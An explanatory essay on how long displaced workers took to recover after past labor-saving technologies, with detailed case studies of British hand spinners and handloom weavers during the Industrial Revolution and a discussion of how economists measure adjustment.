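# How Long Workers Took to Adjust to Past Labor-Displacing Technologies, and What Set the Duration

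## What does it mean for workers to have adjusted, and how is the time measured?

A labor-displacing technology is a machine or method that does tasks people used to do for pay, so employers need fewer workers for them. The spinning machines that spread through Britain from the 1770s are an early case and one of the largest. Power looms, threshing machines, tractors and automatic telephone exchanges came later, and AI systems now do some of the writing, programming and analysis that offices used to pay people for. Schneider and Vipond conclude in *The Past and Future of Work* (2023) that new machines have not reduced the total number of jobs over the centuries. That finding does not show how long displaced workers had to wait for work as good as what they lost, or whether they lived long enough to get it.

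How long adjustment takes depends on whose recovery is measured. The clearest recent example comes from trade, where the records are far better than those for older technologies. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed American workers and local labor markets from 2000 to 2019, while Chinese imports were driving factories out of business. By 2019, the hardest-hit places had more than replaced the jobs they lost, an adjustment that took between ten and nineteen years. Almost all of the recovery in employment came from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. The people who had worked in the factories in 2000 had still not, on average, regained their lost earnings after nineteen years.

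### Four durations

Most of what people mean by "adjustment" comes down to one of these:

- *Adoption time* is the number of years from a technology's first commercial use until it does most of the work in question.
- *Worker recovery time* is the number of years until displaced incumbents (people already in the occupation when the technology arrives) earn what similar undisplaced workers earn, if they ever do.
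- *Local recovery time* is the number of years until employment and pay in an affected place return to the level of comparable places.
- *Wage catch-up time* is the number of years until average real wages across the economy have again grown as much as output per worker.

Measuring adoption time requires a starting date, and reasonable people choose different ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates each technology from its first usable product: for electricity the 1896 transmission line from Niagara to Buffalo, for personal computers 1977, for the commercial internet 1995, and for AI the language model GPT-2, in February 2019. Starting AI at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 instead would make its measured adoption time almost four years shorter. The end date is also hard to set, because old methods linger. Sailing ships carried cargo long after steamships came into use,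 and water still powered a good deal of American manufacturing near the end of the nineteenth century. Handloom weavers were still working decades after the first power looms.

How fast a machine spreads also affects the other three durations. If it spreads slowly, an occupation can shrink by attrition (retirement, death and voluntary departure), and few people lose a job. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say made a similar point in 1803, as Küsters and Schneider recount in *What is Technological Unemployment* (2025). He argued that machines take time to build and install, so a government has time to put people to work on canals and roads. Fast adoption can drive workers out of the labor force. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models displaced workers who must all pass through a retraining system of limited capacity. When the queue is long, some who would otherwise have retrained may leave the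 labor force instead.

Recovery time is measured by comparing a worker's earnings with those of similar workers, not with the worker's own past earnings. A man who earns his old wage again after ten years has not recovered if similar men's pay has risen by a fifth in the meantime. The choice of earnings as the measure also matters. In the study of Chinese imports, former factory workers in harder-hit places were less likely to have a job in 2010 than their counterparts elsewhere, by about one percentage point for each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in exposure to the imports. Most of that gap had closed by 2019. Judged by employment alone, these workers had nearly recovered, though many had moved into lower-wage work outside manufacturing. Some workers never recover when earnings are the measure. Earlier research cited by Autor and colleagues found that people who lost jobs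 in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than otherwise similar workers.

A place can also recover by one measure but not another. By 2019, the number of jobs relative to the 2000 population had grown about two percentage points more in harder-hit areas than elsewhere for each standard deviation of exposure. Over the same period, the share of residents with a job fell in those areas relative to others. Both happened because harder-hit areas also lost fewer people to migration, or gained more, than less exposed areas did. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying industries, which is a good reason to include pay in the definition of adjustment.

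Wage catch-up time concerns the whole country, and it needs two more terms. A *real wage* is pay adjusted for prices, so that it measures what a worker can buy. The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers and not to the owners of capital or land. If one adjusts wages and output by the same prices, the two are tied together:

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\text{average real wage}}{\text{output per worker}}$$

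Suppose output per worker rises by 40 percent over some decades while the average real wage rises by 10 percent. If labor's share of income began at 60 percent, it falls to about 47 percent, and wages have fully caught up only when the share returns to 60 percent. A looser test is whether wages are again growing as fast as output per worker, which gives an earlier date because it doesn't require the share to recover. Part of any measured gap between wages and output can also come from the choice of price index, because workers in an industrializing country spend much of their pay on food and rent, while the economy's output includes a lot of cloth and machinery that is getting cheaper.

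None of the four covers *entrants*, the people who would have joined an occupation later if the machine had not come. Entrants can do badly even when incumbents do well. Hillary Vipond's research on English bootmaking, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), found that incumbents rarely lost their places and that the handmade trade shrank because young men stopped joining it. A record of dismissals would miss those young men. In the United States, by contrast, automatic switching pushed incumbent telephone operators out of work or into worse-paid jobs.

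### How a machine changes the demand for labor

A new machine affects the demand for workers in three ways, which occur at different times. First, it displaces workers, as employers stop paying people to do the tasks it can do. Second, it makes production cheaper, so prices fall, customers buy more, and the larger output requires more workers for the tasks the machine cannot do. Customers can also spend the money they save on products from other industries. Third, new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

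Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, combined these effects in a single framework. In their model, new tasks always raise both labor demand and the labor share, while displacement lowers the labor share. Whether workers as a group gain therefore depends on how much output grows and how many new tasks appear, and nothing in the framework guarantees that either will be large enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

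How far the cost effect can protect jobs in the industry itself depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales of a product rise when its price falls by one percent. If wages are the whole cost of a yard of cloth, a machine that cuts the labor in each yard by 10 percent also cuts the price by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by about 20 percent and employment in the industry rises by roughly 8 percent, since 1.2 times 0.9 is 1.08. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 5 percent and employment falls by more than 5 percent. Employment stays the same when the elasticity is about one. In a real industry that break-even point is higher, because wages are only part of the cost and the machine has to be paid for, so the price falls by a smaller percentage than the labor does.

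Even a favorable elasticity does not guarantee any particular worker a job. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics*, which Küsters and Schneider quote, notes that employment in an industry may rise while workers with the old skills remain jobless, if the new jobs are lower-grade or require skills they lack. This is one way local employment can recover while displaced workers do not.

Economists already disagreed about the order in which the effects arrive two hundred years ago. Say held that the harm was "transient", because people must build and maintain the machines and cheaper goods stimulate demand. David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* that retracted most of this. He now argued that employers paid for machines out of the same fund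 that paid wages, so a country's net income could rise while the amount available to support workers fell. His argument implies that employment may return to its earlier level once the machines are built and the capital goes back to paying wages. It includes no estimate of how many years that would take, which is most of what matters to someone out of work.

### Why technological unemployment is hard to detect

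*Technological unemployment* is joblessness, or a lack of enough work, caused by a labor-displacing technology. Economists have rarely said what would count as an instance of it. Küsters and Schneider reviewed articles that use the term in twelve leading economics journals and kept 133 as relevant. Of these, 85 do not define it. Ninety-seven state or imply that technological unemployment is possible and four deny it, but only 36 state or imply that it has ever happened. Ninety-five give no hint of whether it is temporary or permanent.

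"Technological unemployment" is defined so loosely that the same data can confirm or refute it. If a machine put everyone in one occupation out of work and they searched for three years before finding jobs, the national unemployment rate might still not move. In that case, an economist who reserves the term for a rise in the national rate would report no technological unemployment, while one who applies it to occupations would report a severe case. To settle this, Küsters and Schneider propose that every use of the term specify a scale (aggregate, sectoral or occupational, or individual) and a duration.

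The proposal helps, but its definition of when unemployment ends needs care when measuring time. It treats "impermanent occupational" unemployment as over when workers find new employment or choose to leave the labor force. It also follows the International Labour Organization's rule that only people looking for work count as unemployed. Under that rule, a fifty-year-old woman who gives up searching stops being unemployed that day. Measured by worker recovery time, she has not recovered and may never do so.

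For the early machines, the more basic problem is a lack of data. Britain had no national unemployment statistics during its industrialization, and comprehensive information on who did which job is scarce before the middle of the nineteenth century, even for countries that are now rich. Schneider and Vipond trace how this gap shaped a century of debate over British living standards, in which job loss came up repeatedly but then dropped out because no one could measure it. Recent studies that combine several indicators of wellbeing still leave out unemployment for lack of data. Where historians do find people without work, they have to separate the machine's effect from other influences on the demand for labor.

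This problem was worst for women's work. The economic historian J. H. Clapham wrote in 1926 that other rural work had replaced spinning at home and that the effects were severe only for some "widows and others who had lived by spinning". Schneider and Vipond note that he gave no evidence for this claim. Later writers in the debate mostly studied unemployment among men. Women's losses were also harder to see because few women had a formal occupation or a single source of income. Losing one part of their earnings to a machine left them with a mixture of unemployment and too little work, as Benjamin Schneider describes in Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology*. A definition that counts only people with no job at all would leave out most of these women.

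Digitized census records now let researchers measure job loss in particular trades and, in some cases, follow the workers over time. But few studies have examined the long-run consequences for individuals and their children, and a scholar who finds no evidence of lasting harm in an early episode may lack records that could show it.

### How economists isolate a technology's effect

Suppose a town installs machines and its wages then fall. The machines may be to blame, or a bad harvest, or the end of a war. The usual remedy is to compare places or people that were more exposed to the change with others that were less exposed. The study of Chinese imports shows the method in detail. For each local labor market, Autor and colleagues measured how far Chinese goods had moved into the industries in which it specialized, and then estimated, in simplified form,

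$$\Delta Y_i = \mu + \beta E_i + \delta X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta Y_i$ is the change in an outcome, such as employment, in place $i$. $E_i$ is the place's exposure, $X_i$ holds other features such as its region and how much manufacturing it had to begin with, $\mu$ is the change common to all places, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra change that goes with extra exposure. They estimated it separately for 2000 to 2001, for 2000 to 2002 and so on up to 2019. Exposed places have recovered, relative to others, in the year when $\beta$ climbs back to zero. The same equation works for people, with each worker assigned the exposure of the place where he or she worked at the start.

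Exposure is seldom random, however. Farmers and manufacturers tend to buy machines where labor is scarce or expensive, so the places with the most machines may have been doing well already, and a plain comparison would understate the harm. Economists therefore look for an *instrument*, something that shifts adoption but affects workers in no other way. For Chinese imports, the instrument is the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Those sales reflect what Chinese factories had become able to make, and a slump in American demand should have little to do with them. The method depends on the instrument affecting workers in no other way. If demand for some product collapsed in all the rich countries at once, the instrument would pick that up too, so most disputes over such studies are about the instrument.

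Even with an instrument, these estimates are still relative. $\mu$ absorbs any effect common to every place, so a machine that lowered the pay of every worker in the country by the same amount would not affect $\beta$. And if displaced workers move to a less exposed town and push down wages there, the gap between the two towns shrinks although nobody is better off. These comparisons can therefore time the recovery of workers and places, but not the wage catch-up of a whole economy. For that, historians have to rely on national series of wages, prices and output, which they have had to reconstruct for the early nineteenth century.

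## What happened to the women who spun by hand?

Hand spinning was one of the first large occupations that machines destroyed. Spinners draw out wool, cotton or flax and twist it into yarn for weaving. Around 1770, women and children did nearly all of this work in Britain, at home, on wooden wheels. A clothier or his agent usually supplied the fibre, collected the yarn and paid by the pound. In *Stranded spinsters* (2018), Humphries and Schneider report that women often stopped spinning during the harvest and spun hardest in winter, when farms had little other work for them.

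In his Past & Present article, Benjamin Schneider puts the number of spinners at about 700,000, or 8 percent of the British population. Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, had arrived at a higher figure, probably more than a million women and children by the middle of the century. Nobody counted spinners at the time, so estimates of this kind depend on a division:

$$\text{spinners needed} = \frac{\text{pounds of fibre to be spun per week}}{\text{pounds one spinner can spin per week}}$$

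Muldrew assumed that a spinner produced 6 pounds of yarn a week for traditional woollens and 2.5 pounds for finer cloths. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider checked this against the account books of workhouses, spinning schools and an Essex merchant. Apart from one workshop that made very coarse yarn, they found weekly averages between about 1 and 3.5 pounds. If each spinner produced less, more spinners were needed, so this correction alone would raise Muldrew's total. Humphries and Schneider's lower estimate must therefore have another cause, presumably different figures for how much fibre Britain had to spin. Their estimate for 1750, more than 500,000, assumes that everyone spun full time, so it counts full-time jobs rather than people.

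Income from spinning mattered to poor families even though the pay was low. Muldrew estimates that spinning could bring in over 30 percent of a poorer household's income, though Humphries and Schneider think he overstates the wages. A 1796 family budget from Seend in Wiltshire, reported in Pinchbeck's *Women Workers and the Industrial Revolution 1750-1850* (1930), suggests a similar share. The father earned 8 shillings a week as a farm laborer, while his wife and oldest child earned 4 shillings and sixpence by spinning. Machines had already pushed down the price of spinning in Seend by then, and the family had previously earned much more from it.

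### Cotton went first

Cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in 1764, let one person spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame replaced muscle with a water wheel, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 made finer yarn. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of labor on the mule of 1780 and 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. By the 1790s hardly anyone in Britain still spun cotton by hand.

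Wool and flax spinning mechanized later, and the pace in wool varied widely from place to place. In 1796 the social investigator Frederick Eden found six or seven hundred women in the Devon parish of South Tawton in constant work spinning for local serge makers. In Seend, hand spinning had fallen into disuse by the same year. William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution* reports that jennies at Barnstaple had worried the spinners by 1791 without noticeably affecting the trade, and that rioters in Suffolk were still attacking what seem to have been newly introduced jennies in 1816. Factory spinning had completely taken over by the 1830s.

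The machines lowered many spinners' pay before putting them out of work. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, employers began to ask for finer thread at the old price per pound, so a woman had to work longer for the same money. By the 1790s, spinning wool rarely paid more than fourpence to sixpence a day.

### What the parishes reported

Schneider had no statistics, so he relied on written descriptions. His *Past & Present* article uses more than 200 qualitative sources. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (Schneider, 2023), uses more than 2,200 observations from such sources. Three surveys provide most of the structure. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and recorded local employment. Eden published a study of the poor in 1797 that covered fewer places than Young's. In 1834, a royal commission on the Poor Law,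 the system of parish relief, asked parishes about work for women and children.

Young found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Eden later found only a few places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834, parishes reported much less work for women. Of the 1,563 that answered, 34 percent reported little or irregular work and 14 percent reported none. Nineteen percent called the work seasonal, including some of those that reported little or irregular work. Several respondents mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

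Young's tours and the 1834 replies could describe different places, so Schneider also compared the locations that appear in both. Around 1770, all of these locations had work for women, and only one had little or irregular work. More than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

Factories replaced very few of these jobs. In the 1851 census, factory spinners were less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of them were men and boys. Women and girls who spun in factories were therefore less than 0.5 percent of the population, compared with nearly 8 percent who spun by hand in 1770. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed other kinds of work. Britain's population had more than doubled by 1851, so the number of female spinners fell slightly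 less steeply than their share, but at most about 100,000 worked in factories.

The 7.5 percent is the size of the gap that other trades had to fill, not an unemployment rate, since some of these women found other work. Almost nobody who was spinning in 1770 was still alive in 1851, so by then the people who needed those trades were mostly the spinners' daughters and granddaughters.

The parish replies have limits too. Each parish counts equally, whatever its size, so 14 percent of parishes without work does not mean 14 percent of women without work. One respondent may also have called work "little" where another called it "irregular". Part of the change between Young's evidence and the replies may come from a difference in purpose, since Young was mainly interested in farming, whereas the commissioners asked directly about women's employment in an inquiry into the cost of poor relief.

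The effect of machines is also hard to separate from other changes in the countryside. Pinchbeck did not think machinery was the fundamental cause of rural distress in the 1790s. War had raised food prices and disrupted trade, and landowners were enclosing common land that poor families had used. Demand for labor on grain farms was also falling. The matched places show that spinning disappeared and that nothing adequate had replaced it by 1834, but not how much of the shortage of work would have remained if hand spinning had survived.

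### Did other work absorb the spinners?

An older view holds that spinners hardly suffered. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that workers stopped resisting spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because displaced labor "was soon absorbed by an expansion of trade". They thought the displaced workers moved into weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are otherwise pessimistic about the effects of early industrial machinery, repeat this account. They add that handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and that abundant machine-made yarn drew in thousands of new weavers, including many former spinners.

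The Hammonds inferred a lack of distress partly from a lack of riots, which is weak evidence because most of the people affected were women scattered across villages. Some protest also continued. Cotton spinners petitioned Parliament about their distress in 1780, and the Suffolk riots took place in 1816.

Pinchbeck offers a better way to settle the question because she separates cotton from wool. Cotton spinners lived close together in and around Lancashire, where the whole trade was growing. Many were the wives and daughters of weavers, who gained from cheaper yarn. Others found work preparing cotton for the new machines, or bought a small jenny and kept spinning at home. A writer in 1779 claimed that a woman who had earned 3 shillings a week or less at the wheel could earn more than 7 on a jenny.

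Even the women who took up the jenny at home did well only briefly. Competition cut their rates, and larger jennies moved into workshops, where men operated them. Mule spinning became a skilled man's job. By 1788 jenny spinning in cottages had ended, so some women who had adapted to one machine lost their work to the next. If the husband was a weaver, the household could be better off throughout, even though the wife's own earnings disappeared.

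Wool spinners lived in almost every part of the country, many of them in farming villages with no other industry. A pamphleteer wrote in *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794* (c. 1794, excerpted in Modern History Sourcebook) that the men and boys who combed wool might find other work, but that laborers' wives and daughters had only occasional field work. The pamphleteer put the loss for a wife and four children at six or seven shillings a week, but was campaigning against the machines, and the figure is probably too high. Still, Pinchbeck, who thought that industrialization on the whole improved women's position, agreed that nothing replaced spinning in most of these villages.

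The women didn't move to the mills because there were too few jobs and because the early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in isolated areas far from the old spinning villages. Pay was not the obstacle, since Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory wages in the 1790s were about twice what hand spinners had typically earned over the century. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a farm laborer who moved his family to a mill might well lose his own work. Many owners avoided this difficulty by taking orphans from the parishes as apprentices.

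The two accounts therefore disagree mostly because they describe different people. The Hammonds' account fits the cotton districts of the northwest between about 1780 and 1800, and it fits men and weaving households better than it fits women who depended on their own spinning. Schneider's fits women in the farming counties from the 1790s into the 1830s. Spinners in general did not find other work quickly, and the quick absorption the Hammonds describe was into handloom weaving, which was soon mechanized too.

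### Did women choose to stop?

Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, argue that spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen substantially, and that families came to depend on a male breadwinner whose wage often could not support them. They dispute some scholars' view that women left paid work during industrialization because they preferred housework or leisure, a choice usually said to have become affordable as men's wages rose.

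There is some evidence that some women stopped spinning by choice. Cunningham reports that better pay for weaving made some women and children unwilling to compete with a jenny, and Pinchbeck thought that men's higher earnings in cotton made it less necessary for wives to work. Both observations come from the textile trades in good years. In Seend, by contrast, Eden noted that men's wages had not risen enough to make up for their wives' lost earnings.

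*The Industrial Revolution* also contains a harsher claim, that the "idler part of the women" were content with parish relief and even destroyed their wheels. Magistrates in Berkshire and elsewhere were by then paying families allowances in place of lost spinning income. But Eden found that a woman spinning flax in the north of England had to work ten or twelve hours to earn fourpence. Giving up spinning at that wage was a choice, but it is little evidence of whether a woman would have refused decent work. The replies of 1834 also describe a shortage of jobs, which is hard to explain by women's preference for staying at home.

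The effects on women's employment may have lasted much longer than the unemployment. Schneider writes in the Past & Present piece that it took until the 1980s for British women to do as much paid work as they had before industrialization, and that the loss of spinning was likely an important reason. Humphries and Schneider attribute the delay to families reorganizing around a male earner and a wife who did the unpaid work, an arrangement that employers and later the welfare state took for granted. This is plausible, but so much else affected women's work over those two centuries that nobody can say how much of the delay the spinning machines caused.

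### How long the adjustment took

Adoption time is the easiest duration to measure. Cotton spinning took about 25 years to mechanize, from the jenny in 1764 to the near-disappearance of hand spinning around 1790. Wool spinning took between 20 and 40 years, depending on the district, counting from the spread of jennies around 1790.

How long the spinners took to recover is much less certain, because no source tracks individual women. Some cotton spinners were earning more than before within a few years, until larger machines displaced them again. For wool spinners in farming villages, there is no sign of a general recovery within their lifetimes. A woman who lost her spinning work at 25 in 1795 would have been 64 when the commissioners' questions arrived, and in many parishes women still had little paid work. Most spinners like her probably never regained what they had lost, but this is an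 inference from conditions in their villages.

Many of the matched places had not recovered by 1834, roughly four decades after machines began to take over wool spinning. The survey data end there, so forty years is a minimum for the recovery time. This measure of recovery is looser than the one economists use for modern cases, because it compares each place with its own past and covers the availability of work but not pay.

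## Why did handloom weaving take decades to disappear?

Machine-spun yarn created most of the jobs in cotton handloom weaving. Before Arkwright's water frame, British spinners could rarely make cotton thread strong enough for the warp (the lengthwise threads of a cloth), so Lancashire weavers used linen for the warp and cotton only for the weft (the crosswise threads). Cheap, strong machine-spun yarn let them use cotton for both. Bythell's *The labour force*, a chapter of *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), describes the cotton hand weavers as a workforce that did not exist before the 1770s and had effectively vanished by the late 1840s.

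Hand-loom weavers usually worked at home on yarn from a manufacturer, who paid them by the piece. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that Britain had about 37,000 of these weavers in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. The early figures are less precise than they look, because they come from dividing the yarn that weavers must have used by an assumed output per worker.

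The table shows Allen's figures alongside weekly earnings that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910 and Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. Twelve pence made a shilling, and twenty shillings made a pound.

| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand weavers | Hand weavers' weekly earnings (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 | – |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 | 240 |
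| 1812–13 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 | – |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 | 99 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 | – |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 | – |

Weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. Between 1806 and 1820 weekly earnings dropped by almost 60 percent, while the number of weavers grew by 30 percent. Wood's count then stays at 240,000 until 1831 and falls to 135,000 in 1839, 53,000 in 1847 and 3,000 in 1862.

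Bythell warns in *Wages* that piece rates are very hard to convert into actual earnings, because output varied so much from one weaver to another. But family budgets show the same decline. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and only 12 by 1833. After rent, loom repairs and similar costs, those 12 shillings left 7 shillings and ninepence for food and clothing.

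### How a slow machine could compete

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the idea, but never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport had the first commercial success, with a design he patented in 1802. His loom was still slower than a good hand weaver. It averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while the weaver averaged 65 over the working day, allowing for stops to set up the loom and mend threads.

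Allen identifies three advantages that made up for this. A mill could run its looms for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. Mill owners hired women and paid them less than hand weavers then earned. The dressing machine, dating from 1803, stiffened the warp with flour before it went onto the loom, which let one weaver and an assistant run two looms.

To test whether these advantages were enough, Allen calculated the cost of weaving a standard 29-yard piece of cotton in a mill of 100 looms. Most of his data came from John Lyons's 1977 dissertation on the Lancashire power loom. The building, the engine and much of the payroll cost the same however fast the looms ran, so faster looms spread those costs over more cloth. At the prices of 1800 to 1817, a hand-woven piece cost about 300 pence. A power loom with a dressing machine could match that cost at 33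 picks a minute, slightly below the speed Horrocks had reached.

Allen then repeated the calculation for a Britain without the yarn boom. Around 1770 a weaver had earned about 70 percent of a building laborer's wage. If that ratio had persisted, a hand-woven piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to compete. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. In the published version of the study, *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018), Allen therefore argues that the weavers' high earnings contributed to the adoption of the power loom, which impoverished them.

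The exact speeds depend on the assumptions. In an earlier draft, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) assumed that without a boom weavers would have earned as much as building laborers, and got about 64 picks instead of 70. The gap between 64 and 35 is still wide, so it seems safe to conclude that high pay brought the power loom into use at least fifteen years early. Allen also suggests that without the boom the machine might never have been invented. That would be true only if nobody had been willing to pay for the extra development, which a cost model can't establish.

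### How low pay kept the handloom in business

A hand weaver's income was whatever remained of the price of the cloth once everyone else had taken their share:

$$\text{weekly income} = (\text{price of a piece} - \text{yarn} - \text{manufacturer's costs}) \times \text{pieces per week}$$

A modest fall in the price of cloth could therefore ruin a weaver. On Allen's figures, a good weaver made slightly more than two pieces a week. If the price of a piece fell from 300 to 245 pence and nothing else changed, he would lose about 115 pence a week, almost half the usual earnings Wood gives for 1806.

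Handlooms stayed in use because weavers who accepted lower rates could still sell their work as faster power looms made cloth cheaper. A manufacturer who could get cloth woven that cheaply had less reason to build a mill, which cost about £4,500 for 100 looms. Handlooms tied up hardly any of his money, and in a slump he could stop giving out yarn.

Power looms kept getting faster, from about 76 picks a minute in 1822 to 100 in 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 in 1860. The size of their advantage over the handloom is disputed. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that by the mid-1820s one boy with two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Allen's speeds and working hours imply a ratio of about three. The lower ratio fits the handloom's slow decline much better, since almost no pay cut could have offset a fifteenfold disadvantage.

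Economic historians have also disagreed about when power weaving became cheaper than hand weaving. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving of one kind of cloth was still competitive in the mid-1830s. Lyons objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed one power loom per weaver when two was normal. Allen mostly sides with Lyons and finds that power weaving was cheaper for most cloths from the 1820s. *The Industrial Revolution* nevertheless describes mills whose cloth cost somewhat more than hand-woven cloth. Their owners could fill an order on time, while an employer of cottage weavers might misjudge by two or three weeks when all his cloth would come back.

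The type of cloth also affected how long handloom weaving lasted. Early power looms handled only coarse calicoes, and by about 1820 they could also weave medium grades. As late as 1840, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, people doubted that machines would ever weave certain fabrics, and power looms could not make the full range of Lancashire cottons until about 1860. This left some work for hand weavers. Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60* finds that small manufacturers with just an office or warehouse were still putting work out to them in the 1850s.

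By the 1840s, power looms had driven most cotton hand weavers in Britain out of business. The looms could also weave linen with small modifications, but weavers in Ulster still made it by hand. Allen attributes the difference to Ulster's lower wages, since it had access to the same machines and was closely tied to Britain in most other ways. The Famine of the 1840s then killed or drove out so many people that wages rose in the 1850s, and power weaving spread quickly. William Charley gave the same explanation in his 1862 book on the flax trade, writing that while a man would work a handloom for a shilling a day, people in the trade felt that a power loom could hardly be cheaper.

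Better machines may also have caused some of the switch, since power looms had become much faster during the 1840s. Kevin James, a historian whom Allen cites, argues that adoption in Ulster remained slow even after wages rose, because linen looms needed further adjustments. But Charley, who was writing at the time, put wages first.

### How much of the fall in pay did power looms cause?

The spread of power looms is a poor explanation for the collapse of hand weavers' wages before 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse to these looms and present the weavers as victims of automation, but in 1813 there were 2,400 power looms and about 212,000 hand weavers. Ten thousand weavers went on strike that year, and *The Industrial Revolution* rules out machinery as the reason for their distress because the power loom was "still in its infancy".

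Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the whole cotton industry imply that hand weavers earned about 165 pence a week in 1815. By this rough estimate, about 45 percent of the fall in their earnings between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1815, when power looms wove around 5 percent of cotton cloth, and about 85 percent had happened by 1820, when power looms wove 10 percent.

Overcrowding explains much of the early decline. Bythell, in *Wages*, counts handloom weaving among the "large and relatively unskilled trades", which made it easy to enter. In an 1828 account excerpted by Fordham University, the manufacturer William Radcliffe recalled that demand for cloth had drawn in workers "of every age and description". He dated the trade's golden age to 1788–1803 and thought the trade had declined ever since. According to the local history site Cottontown, the middlemen who gave out the yarn also undercut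 one another and passed each price cut on to the weavers.

Weavers responded to lower rates by working more, which made the glut worse. In the best years, by a common account, they had worked four days a week. By the 1830s they were working six days of 14 to 16 hours. *The Industrial Revolution* describes the longer hours as increasing production and pushing the weavers deeper into misery. For years, lower pay led weavers to offer more work, whereas in most trades it leads people to offer less, which eventually helps pay recover.

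In the slump after the Napoleonic Wars, the weekly earnings of the family near Colne fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 27 in 1816. Power looms can hardly have been the main cause, because so few existed in those years.

Hand weavers still made nine-tenths of the cloth in 1820, so competition among them probably did more than power looms to set its price. A small number of machines could in principle have set the price, and so lowered everyone's pay, if mill owners could have expanded quickly whenever hand-woven cloth became too expensive. But they added fewer than 12,000 looms between 1813 and 1820. Allen's dates make a stronger case for blaming power looms. He estimates pay from the price of one medium-grade cloth and has the golden age lasting until 1817, which moves more of the decline into the years when power looms were spreading. However, Wood's averages and the Colne budgets both indicate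 an earlier fall, and they are closer to what ordinary weavers lived on.

Power looms hurt hand weavers more after 1820. Demand for cotton cloth was still growing rapidly, but power looms met nearly all of the increase. Otherwise, with the number of hand weavers now level, the growth should have raised their pay again. In the national wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, and assuming a six-day week, weavers earned about 60 percent as much as builders' laborers in 1820 and about 45 percent in 1830. Allen gives 70 percent for the time before the boom. Overcrowding and the slump had wiped out the boom's gains, and the power loom then prevented a recovery and pushed weavers' relative pay well below its level before the boom.

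David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during these years. In May 1817 he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labor. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, where he would have heard much about wages too low to live on. That August, the authorities violently broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre. Weavers' anger was part of the background to the meeting. Ricardo set out his new view in the chapter "On Machinery" in 1821. In a letter that June he went further, writing that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would want to hire people.

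Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' situation probably influenced Ricardo, though they say nobody has identified a moment when he changed his view. If they are right, his conclusion was sound but the weavers were a poor example of it, because machines had caused little of their distress by then. His argument about the fund that pays wages doesn't depend on the example.

### Why weavers stayed

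By 1820 the average cotton mill worker earned 124 pence a week and the average hand weaver 99, so weavers who could get mill jobs had a financial reason to take them. Landes attributed the slow exodus to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for factory discipline. The historian E. P. Thompson described what weavers would lose by becoming mill "hands". A weaving family worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and ate when it chose.

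Some weavers surely felt this way, but most had no such choice. In 1820 there were 240,000 hand weavers and only 11,000 weaving jobs in mills. Cotton mills added about 61,000 jobs between 1820 and 1831, including jobs in spinning. Even if hand weavers had taken all of these jobs, three-quarters of the weavers would still have been at their looms. Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, also found that weavers left the trade slowly until factory work of all kinds began to expand in the cotton districts in the 1820s.

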